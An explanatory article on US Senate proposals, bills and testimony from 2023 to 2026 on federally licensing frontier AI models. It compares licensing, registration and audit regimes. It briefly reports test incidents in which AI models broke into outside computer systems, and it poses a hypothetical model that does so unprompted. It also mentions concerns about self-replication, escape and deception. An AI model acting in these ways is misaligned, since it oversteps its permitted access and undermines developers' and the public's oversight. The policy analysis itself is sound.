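# US Senate proposals for a federal agency to license frontier AI, 2023–2024

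## What a federal AI license would have been

Between May 2023 and December 2024, several groups of United States senators proposed putting frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the companies behind them, under a federal regulator. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time; in 2023 these were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. Most versions would have required a company to get the regulator's permission before building or releasing such a model. Part of the industry backed the idea. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new agency to license advanced systems, and how Senator Lindsey Graham immediately welcomed the suggestion. Congress enacted none of the proposals, and the United States still has no federal AI license.

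The senators put their ideas into three bills and two frameworks. The frameworks were statements of principle for a law that somebody would still have to draft, so the Senate could not pass them as legislation.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18, 2023 | Digital Platform Commission Act | Michael Bennet (D), Peter Welch (D) | Bill (S. 1671) |
| July 27, 2023 | Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act | Elizabeth Warren (D), Lindsey Graham (R) | Bill (S. 2597) |
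| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Richard Blumenthal (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Framework |
| April 16, 2024 | Romney–Reed framework | Mitt Romney (R), Jack Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), Angus King (I) | Framework |
| December 19, 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Maggie Hassan (D) | Bill (S. 5616) |

A bill can fail at any of several steps. The Senate first refers it to the committee that handles its subject. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), a bill tracker's page, shows the Warren–Graham bill going to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced and lists no later action. The committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills never get one. A simple majority of the Senate can pass a bill,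 but ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 senators, so in practice most bills need 60 votes. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so a licensing bill needed at least nine Republican votes even if all 51 supported it. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. All this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. When the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the last bill in the table was introduced, every pending bill lapsed, and a sponsor who wanted to continue had to introduce a new bill.

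### A license and its alternatives

A license is government permission to do something that would be illegal without it. The government can refuse it, limit it or take it back. The example most Americans know is probably the approval of new drugs. As the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains to consumers, with rare exceptions, nobody may sell a new drug until its maker has convinced the agency with evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use.

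Regulators license different things. The FDA approves products, state bars admit people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the construction and the operation of commercial reactors, so its control starts long before a reactor produces electricity. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the AI counterparts: a license to deploy a given model, a license to develop one at all, and a license for a company to operate in the business. The difference matters because a deployment license does nothing about a model stolen from the lab before release. Regulators also differ in how much discretion they keep. A vaccine maker faces a long list of required studies and submissions, while the Treasury office that runs economic sanctions grants many of its licenses case by case.

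Registration requires much less than licensing. A company tells the government who it is and what it is doing, and carries on without waiting for approval. Most drug factories must register with the FDA, and the agency warns that registration "does not denote approval" of the factory or of what it makes. When reports of accidents come in, a register helps the regulator tell which product they concern and whom to call. Notification is narrower still, since a company only has to tell the regulator before it takes one particular step. For example, a company must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before it starts selling a new infant formula. The agency reviews the submission and can object, but it does not approve the formula.

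In an audit, an outsider checks a company's claims against a standard. Accounting firms audit publicly traded companies every year under the supervision of a federal body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and Guha and colleagues suggest similar supervision for AI auditors in their 2023 brief. Under self-certification, the company does the checking. Carmakers certify that their new cars meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of the cars afterward and can order recalls. Under liability, the courts set the standard. Someone injured by a defective power tool can sue the manufacturer, and the threat of damages is supposed to make manufacturers careful. Liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and only up to what the manufacturer can pay.

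The labels "license" and "registration" are not reliable guides to these proposals, so the feature to look for is whether the government could refuse permission. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives copy), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly enough to include a registration. Pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits and can reject a product, so Guha and colleagues count this as licensing under another name. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also mixes the terms. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023), the senators proposed a licensing regime and then wrote that developers of sophisticated general-purpose models "should be required to register."

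### Trigger, remit and oversight body

A licensing law has to define what brings a model or a company under it. The trigger can be the amount of computing used in training, a capability the model turns out to have, how the model is used, or how many people use it. Each has drawbacks. Computing is a convenient trigger because a developer can work out the size of a training run beforehand, but Guha and colleagues point out that a company could train several models just under the threshold and combine their outputs, and that smaller models can be dangerous too. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before the model exists.

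The drafter must also settle the remit, meaning the harms and activities on which the regulator may act. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds of harm that people have wanted AI law to address, including bias, surveillance, lost jobs, environmental damage, concentrated market power and catastrophe. A regulator could have authority over all ten or only one. The trigger and remit have to fit each other, and it is easy to mismatch them. For example, a law against biased hiring that applied only to the largest models would miss most hiring software.

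A licensing system also needs a body to run it. This could be an independent commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which has several members with fixed terms and sits outside the cabinet departments. It could be an office inside a department, such as the export-control bureau in the Commerce Department, which answers to a cabinet secretary. Or it could be an interagency group, which draws its authority and much of its staff from several departments that have to agree with one another. The model for such a group is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. In the letter that Senator Reed's office (2024) published with the Romney–Reed framework, the four senators left the choice open, listing an interagency group, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possibilities.

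### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

While the senators were drafting their proposals, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies and can only rely on powers the president already has. For the part on frontier models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defense.

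The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

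That is a capability trigger, with the weakness just described, so the order added a number for the time being. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions of its own, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that is, single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A common rule of thumb gives some sense of the scale:

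training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. By this rule, a model with one trillion parameters crosses 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, though OpenAI has never published the figure. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size, running at its maximum speed, would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the maximum.

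Companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected the training and the parameters against theft, and what they had found in red-team tests, which attack a system on purpose to find its flaws. These tests included whether the model made biological weapons easier to get and whether it could replicate itself. Once a company had reported, it could go ahead, because nothing in these provisions let the Commerce Department refuse a training run or hold back a release, however bad the results. By the definitions above, this was registration with extensive disclosure, and a license would have been a large step further.

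President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House (2025) reported to Congress that March, but the Romney–Reed framework had already adopted its 10^26 threshold. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement. The administration nonetheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

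### What "feasible" can mean

People who call AI licensing infeasible may mean different things. They may mean that it cannot pass Congress (political feasibility), or that no agency would have the staff, money or expertise to run it (administrative feasibility, which Guha and colleagues call institutional). They may also doubt that the methods exist to do what the law demands (technical feasibility). For a frontier license, the technical question is whether anyone can identify a dangerous model before its release or, under a development license, before its training is finished.

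Whether a licensing proposal could pass the Senate and whether an agency could carry it out are separate questions. Congress might create an agency after a scare, only for the agency to be unable to hire the staff it needed. In 2023, Guha and colleagues put the share of new AI doctorates going into government below 1 percent, and thought that setting up the agency, criteria and tests needed for licensing would take months, if not years. Senators might also decline to support a workable test for dangerous models. The failure of licensing bills to pass in 2023 and 2024 is therefore some evidence about the politics of those years but, on its own, very little evidence about whether an agency could have done the job.

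### Four test cases

The five proposals differ more than their statements of purpose suggest, so it is more useful to compare what each would have done about a particular system. This section first tries that approach on Executive Order 14110.

- **Case A** is a general-purpose model of GPT-4's class, released to the public in 2023. Senators were reacting to systems like this one, yet on Epoch AI's estimate it falls below 10^26 operations, and the order's interim threshold would have missed it.
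- **Case B** is a hiring tool built on a small model. An employer uses it to rank applicants, and it may mark some groups down unfairly. Its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so only a trigger that looks at use (or perhaps at the size of the company) would catch it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already examines AI in employment decisions, so a new regulator would be sharing the field.
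- **Case C** is a very large model, above 10^26 operations, that could help a user make a biological weapon. The bad intention is the user's. The developer would have had to report its test results under the order and could then have released the model anyway.
- **Case D** is a very large model that breaks into outside computer systems though nobody asked it to. There is no malicious user to screen out, and the break-in may happen while the developer is still training or testing the model, when a license that applies only at release has not yet come into play. The order at least covered the period of training, and two of its three examples of dangerous capability come close to this case, but again the duty was only to report.

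## What witnesses told the Senate, and what the companies said later

Between May and September 2023, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings on how to regulate AI. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Five of the nine witnesses came from companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Dick Durbin telling the first panel that he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them."

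### Altman's proposal

Three people testified on May 16: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims. Altman raised licensing in his opening statement and supplied the details under questioning. He was most specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for the two or three rules they would impose as "queen or king for a day." Put together, his answers describe a system that would work roughly like this:

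1. Congress creates a new agency, and any developer working above a certain level of capability needs a license from it. In his opening statement Altman applied the requirement to both the development and the release of a model.
2. The agency adopts safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model has to pass specific tests before its developer can deploy it. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from the developer's computers.
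3. Experts from outside both the company and the agency audit whether the model meets the standards.
4. The agency can take the license away. When Graham suggested that the threat of going out of business would make companies careful, Altman replied that revocation should clearly be among the agency's powers.

Altman's proposal was for a full license, which might have applied before a model was trained. Hawley asked him about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman rejected a fixed-length pause and said that what mattered was audits, red-team tests and safety standards that a model must pass "before training," but he did not explain how anyone would test a model before training it.

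His written submission was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities," together with incentives for companies to comply. He wanted testing inside and outside the company before release, publication of the results, and a process for a broad range of experts to keep the standards up to date. The submission did not include a request for a new agency. A senator could have left the hearing thinking that OpenAI had endorsed a license, but because Altman wrote "or," the company could later have backed only a register without contradicting the submission.

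Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on which models would need a license. Altman answered that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, which the agency would have to raise or lower as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to require a license for models with certain listed capabilities, a rule he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He first offered to send the list later, but when Ossoff told him to "opine," he named influencing a person's behavior or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

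Altman's suggestion of persuasion as a threshold for licensing fits badly with what he had already told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii. She doubted that anyone could design a license for such a widely used tool, and he replied that he did not want one for what current models could do. He wanted it for what might come as the field approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. But earlier in the same hearing he had told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. If persuasion was the threshold, GPT-4 was arguably near it already, so Altman's proposal left unclear which models would need a license.

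Altman's plan would not have required a license for the GPT-4-class model (Case A), based on what he told Hirono, or for the hiring tool (Case B). It would have required one for the model that helps with a biological weapon (Case C), because he named that capability as a threshold. The model that breaks into other systems unprompted (Case D) is close to his example of self-replication and escape, and a license covering development could have applied to it before release.

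### Regulating uses, or reviewing products

Montgomery disagreed with Altman about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation," with rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the likely effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so. Montgomery told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, took much the same approach.

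She argued for using existing regulators mainly to avoid delay. They had said they could already act within their own fields, and she did not want action on present harms to wait while Congress designed a new body. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in hiring is already responsible, whether it relied on a person or on software. For Case B, this is a better answer than Altman's. Coons objected that the existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Hirono raised a more basic objection. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator that looks only at uses has trouble deciding in advance what to do about the model. This difficulty is severe in Cases C and D, because no honest company would ever declare the dangerous use.

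Marcus wanted a review before release, modeled on the FDA's review of drugs. A developer would have to make a "safety case," a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientists from outside the company would judge it before the developer got its license. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would watch products after release and could recall them, and he asked for funding for research to make models more trustworthy. He suggested a cabinet-level organization to oversee all this, arguing that the risks were too many and the field was moving too fast for agencies working separately. He hoped for an international body as well.

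Unlike Altman, Marcus repeatedly proposed scale of use as the trigger for review. He said somebody should look at a product before it goes to 100 million people, while a release to one million or ten million could help find problems early. On that test, ChatGPT would have needed review, and so would Case A if it became popular enough. He was also worried about AutoGPT, a program other developers had built on OpenAI's technology to let a model write code and use the internet on its own. He thought an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before such a program was released. But a test based on user numbers would not cover a model that breaks into other computers during its developer's own tests, before it has any users.

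### The senators' questions about an agency

Graham got the clearest answers of the day because he pressed for direct ones. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked Altman whether AI tools should require one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for a license and would be "enthusiastic" about an agency more nimble than Congress. Montgomery began to explain that she would build on what already existed, but Graham interrupted to ask whether there should be an agency. She said she did not think so. She was more open to licensing, answering "potentially, yes" for some of these tools. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology needed no agency.

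Later in the hearing, Montgomery became slightly more open to a new agency. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey listed several federal agencies that regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine a need for something similar for AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should therefore work on a tailored agency, she answered that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses and to understand new risks, "so, yes." These answers are weak evidence that IBM supported a new agency, and her prepared position is a better guide to the company's view.

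Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer his proposed rules if Congress adopted them. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and he offered to send the names of people who could administer the rules. Finding independent regulators would be difficult because most people who understood frontier models in 2023 worked for the companies that the agency would regulate, and Altman, who was offering to suggest regulators, led one of those companies. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said that his pay covered his health insurance and that he held no equity in OpenAI.

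That was as close as any senator came to accusing Altman personally of self-interest. Hawley said agencies in general "usually get captured" by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He suggested instead giving anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue, including in class actions. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, since they can take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways they would. Hawley replied that the threat of a $100 billion suit changes a company's behavior long before a verdict.

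Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who had just said the country "absolutely" needed an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which rules look like action but change little and cost so much to follow that only the largest companies can stay in business. Altman, whose company stood to gain if that happened, raised a similar danger. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, not on startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He also worried that heavy rules would slow American companies and let China move ahead. When Booker asked about concentration, Altman said few companies would be able to train the most advanced models in any case, and that a small number would be easier to watch.

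Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, was the least impressed by the idea of an agency in itself. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em." He could think of five failures for every success in federal regulation. The panel did not answer his concern about administrative feasibility.

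### July and September

The second hearing, on July 25, came four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei concentrated on the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He testified that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on the internet, and that current models could fill in a few of those steps, incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in the rest within two or three years. He therefore wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release,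 including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. Making those tests compulsory would have the effect of a deployment license, though his recommendations did not depend on a new agency. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage and that nobody could yet reliably detect everything a model could do, so he asked Congress to fund the work, notably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards.

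Bengio explicitly called for licensing both organizations and people. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harms and to admit independent auditors, and regulators would restrict systems that posed unacceptable risk. He wanted this regulation to be "agile", both nationally and internationally, because he expected the rules to need frequent change. Russell listed behavior that no system should ever show, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and he wanted systems that behaved this way taken off the market. He insisted that a regulatory agency was unavoidable, arguing that if AI was going to account for most of the economy's output, it could not be the one major technology without a regulator. Of all the testimony in the three hearings, Russell's list comes closest to describing Case D.

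Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework on September 8. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised it in his testimony on September 12. He asked for licenses for advanced models and for uses in high-risk settings, and for an independent agency to supervise them.

Smith had been saying much the same since the spring. On May 25, nine days after Altman's appearance, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposes different rules for three layers of the technology. Applications, the products people use, would be regulated mainly through existing laws and agencies. The most capable models underlying those applications would require a license from a new agency. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, test the model extensively with internal and outside experts before release, and monitor it afterward. The third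 layer is the data centers, whose operators would also need licenses and have to meet security and safety standards. The licensed models would run only in licensed data centers.

The blueprint was more detailed than anything Altman said in May. It addressed part of Montgomery's objection by leaving uses of AI to the regulators who already handled them. It also proposed licensing a business in which Microsoft was already one of the world's largest operators.

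William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less supportive of licensing. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction and said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so American rules would not work without international cooperation. He could accept stricter licensing and certification for AI services in high-risk sectors, with lighter rules elsewhere. This would license uses of AI, which is closer to IBM's position than to Microsoft's. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, described transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles as "half-measures" that leave a company's power intact. He asked for legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people a system affects, and for outright bans on some uses.

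| Witness | Hearing | On a license | On a new agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 16 | Yes, above a capability threshold; "licensing or registration" in writing | Yes when questioned; not requested in writing |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | May 16 | Potentially, for some tools; preferred rules for uses | No at first; later accepted that one might be needed |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | May 16 | Yes, after a safety review like the FDA's | Yes, at cabinet level |
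| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 25 | Compulsory safety tests before release | Recommendations did not depend on one; asked for funding for NIST |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | July 25 | Yes, for organizations and people | Called for agile national and international regulation |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | July 25 | Stressed fixed limits on behavior, with recall of systems that cross them | Yes |
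| Brad Smith, Microsoft | September 12 | Yes, for advanced models and high-risk uses | Yes, independent |
| William Dally, Nvidia | September 12 | For services in high-risk sectors, where necessary | Emphasized existing law and international cooperation |
| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University | September 12 | Emphasized legal duties and bans | Emphasized the content of the law over the choice of regulator |

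In their 2023 testimony, OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the most important companies, accepted a federal license in principle, and Anthropic accepted compulsory tests before release. Senators could no longer assume that the whole industry would fight the idea. But the witnesses were not responding to a bill, and a company can favor licensing while opposing a bill's threshold, its deadline for the regulator's decision, its penalties and its route of appeal as drafted. At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules," and then turn out to dislike every rule. He added that he sensed a more genuine willingness this time.

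### What the companies did next

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposed licensing. He said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI models would be disastrous for American leadership. He still thought some regulation was good, but he had become more afraid that it would go too far.

Altman seems to have changed his mind, or at least his position, since 2023. He had then proposed "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed," under an agency able to withdraw the license, which amounts to government approval before release. Some of his views were consistent, since he had always wanted to spare small developers and present-day models, and he had warned Welch about losing ground to China. The politics had changed too. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the committee's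 chairman wanted less regulation. We can't tell from testimony alone how much of Altman's change was conviction.

OpenAI's position shifted again on September 9, 2026, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the call followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing. These incidents are real examples of Case D. Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems, with shared standards for when development should slow down or stop.

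Lehane's call uses the word "mandatory" but, unlike the position of May 2023, does not include a license. For details, Lehane refers readers to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company had published in June. Under that plan, the most capable models would have to go through an evaluation before public release at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role, in OpenAI's words, would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

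OpenAI's plan would make the test compulsory but not its result binding, so a company that received a terrible evaluation, published it and released the model anyway would not have broken the evaluation rule. Compared with Altman's four steps, OpenAI kept the tests and the outside audits, replaced the new agency with a stronger CAISI, and dropped both the license and its revocation. It also asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, meaning that federal law would displace them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes that the evaluation would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out, because an understaffed office would miss its deadlines. It adds that methods for measuring several of the risks do not exist yet, and that Congress could displace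 the state laws well before the federal tests were ready. Companies would still face penalties under the plan for breaking the reporting and safety rules, and they would remain liable for severe harms.

OpenAI's record is more concrete in 2026 than in 2023 because it includes support for actual bills, which is better evidence than support for an idea. In the September statement, Lehane endorsed four California bills by number, including some that the company had earlier declined to endorse. One would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and another would register AI auditors. The other two concern children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. As Lehane describes them, none would require a developer to get permission to build or release a frontier model. He also said that OpenAI expected to support federal bills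 that "materially" raised the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently, which could include a licensing bill but does not commit the company to supporting one.

Anthropic, by contrast, called in its June 2026 framework for a federal agency able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and GPT-4 would exceed it by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic had previously supported state laws that require disclosure, but *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the proposal, says that because of the speed of AI progress, transparency alone is "no longer sufficient."

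This is still not quite a license, because a developer would not have to wait for the agency's permission. The developer would hire an independent evaluator, the only party Anthropic mentions licensing, and publish the required reports. The agency could step in only after finding one of four violations: missing reports, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a conclusion by the developer or the evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

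In Case C, an evaluation finds that a model gave real help with a biological weapon and that its safeguards did not hold. OpenAI's plan would require the developer to publish the finding, with redactions for security, and explain its response, while Anthropic's plan would let the government try to stop the developer. Altman's plan of May 2023 was stricter than both because it would have required the model to pass the test first. By June 2026, even Anthropic's plan went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington," according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

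## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The one-page framework that Blumenthal and Hawley announced on September 8, 2023 has five headings, only one of which concerns licensing. At a hearing four days later, Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation," according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's account of the hearing, adds that he claimed no "pride of ownership" over the text and wanted detailed comments on it. Some of the framework's gaps were therefore intentional, but they still matter because the senators never introduced the bill that was supposed to fill them.

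### The license

The framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Because the second category depends on how a model is used, the licensing requirement could apply to small models as well as large ones.

Applicants would have to give the oversight body information about their models. They would also have to run programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over what data goes into a model and how the company handles it) and reporting adverse incidents.

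All four are procedures inside the company. The framework would require a developer to have a testing program, but it does not require models to pass the tests, which was the core of Altman's proposal in May. Read literally, it would let a developer meet the testing condition whatever the results. Blumenthal and Hawley probably meant to require more. A bill could have added a standard for models to meet, but that standard is the hardest part of a licensing law to write.

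The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses." Taken strictly, the phrase covers only applicants, and a bill would have had to extend it to existing license holders. The senators suggested that state attorneys general might enforce the rules alongside the federal body. They also wanted the body to report on the technology's development and its effects on the economy, including jobs. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which would address Hawley's worry about capture. The framework does not mention the size of fines or the revocation of licenses.

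### Lawsuits, exports, disclosure and consumers

The other headings apply to many companies that would never need a license. The heading on legal accountability would make AI companies answer to the oversight body and would let people sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused another "cognizable" harm, meaning one that a court can hear. Hawley had argued in May for a right to sue instead of an agency. The framework includes both, which seems to be a bargain between the two senators.

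The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230, a 1996 provision, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In 2023 it was unclear whether it also protected companies from lawsuits over text their own models had written. The senators also asked Congress to directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated images of child abuse, and election interference, none of which requires a frontier model.

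The senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. The Commerce Department already runs most export licensing, and the framework does not explain how the new body would work with that system. It also does not mention open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can hardly keep an openly released model from China, so a strict export rule could amount to a ban on releasing the most advanced models openly.

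Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to the companies deploying it. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know they were dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. This goes further than Biden's order of the following month, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government but not to the public.

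Under the consumer heading, companies that use AI in "high-risk or consequential situations," such as a bank deciding on a loan, would have to install "safety brakes." Brad Smith of Microsoft also used this term at the hearing, but for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and he compared the brakes to a building's circuit breakers. The senators used the term to include telling people that AI was making a decision about them, and they wanted people to have a right to human review. Consumers would also control how AI systems used their personal data, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

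The framework sets a very wide remit, covering privacy, discrimination, elections, children and trade with adversaries, plus a duty to monitor the labor market. It does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, although the subcommittee had heard testimony about both in July. The testing program might have covered them, but the senators did not specify what developers should test for.

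### What a bill would have had to settle

It is uncertain whether every company covered would have needed a license. The senators used both "register" and "licensing," and people who read the page in its first week interpreted it differently. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to register with an oversight body. Crowell & Moring thought that a company would register and also "pursue a license." Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* (2023) describes a regime that would determine who could develop high-risk models, which amounts to licensing the company. Smith, whom Quartz quotes, compared this to requiring a license to drive a car, which would mean licensing the developer, but then described a check that a model or application must pass before release.

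The senators probably meant registration as a step toward a license. They put "licensing regime" in the heading, made the license conditional on the four programs, and wanted audits of applicants. Those audits would have little point if the oversight body could not reject any applicant.

The framework is less clear about when the oversight body could refuse a license. A missing program would presumably be enough. But if a developer has all four programs, tests its model conscientiously and finds that the model is dangerous, the framework gives the oversight body no rule for deciding whether to refuse the license, attach conditions or grant it anyway. A company refused a license in these circumstances would have good reason to go to court.

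The senators also set no threshold for "sophisticated" in computing power, capability or number of users. GPT-4 was probably the best model available in September 2023. If "sophisticated" meant at least as good as GPT-4, more companies would need a license every year as training became cheaper. If it meant among the best models at the time, few companies would need one, but the oversight body would have to keep raising the threshold.

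"High-risk" is just as vague, and the duty to get a license falls on the developer, who may not know how customers are using the model. A company selling a general image-recognition model might need a license because a police department had started using it on faces.

The senators called the oversight body independent and, under the transparency heading, new. That suggests something like the Federal Trade Commission, but they did not describe its members, how the government would appoint them, or where it would sit. They also did not propose a budget for it, a surprising omission even in a one-page document, given Blumenthal's warning in May about underfunded agencies.

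The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, argued in a short response that to license developers appropriately, Congress first had to define "the key elements of AI safety, responsibility, and harm" that companies should deal with before deployment. CSET did not oppose licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to check how people were using AI and to license AI software. CSET suggested the AI Incident Database, which its researchers worked on, as a starting point for defining harm. The database is a public catalog of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. CSET was also looking into whether market incentives and tort liability, the law of compensation for injuries, could make companies put safety first.

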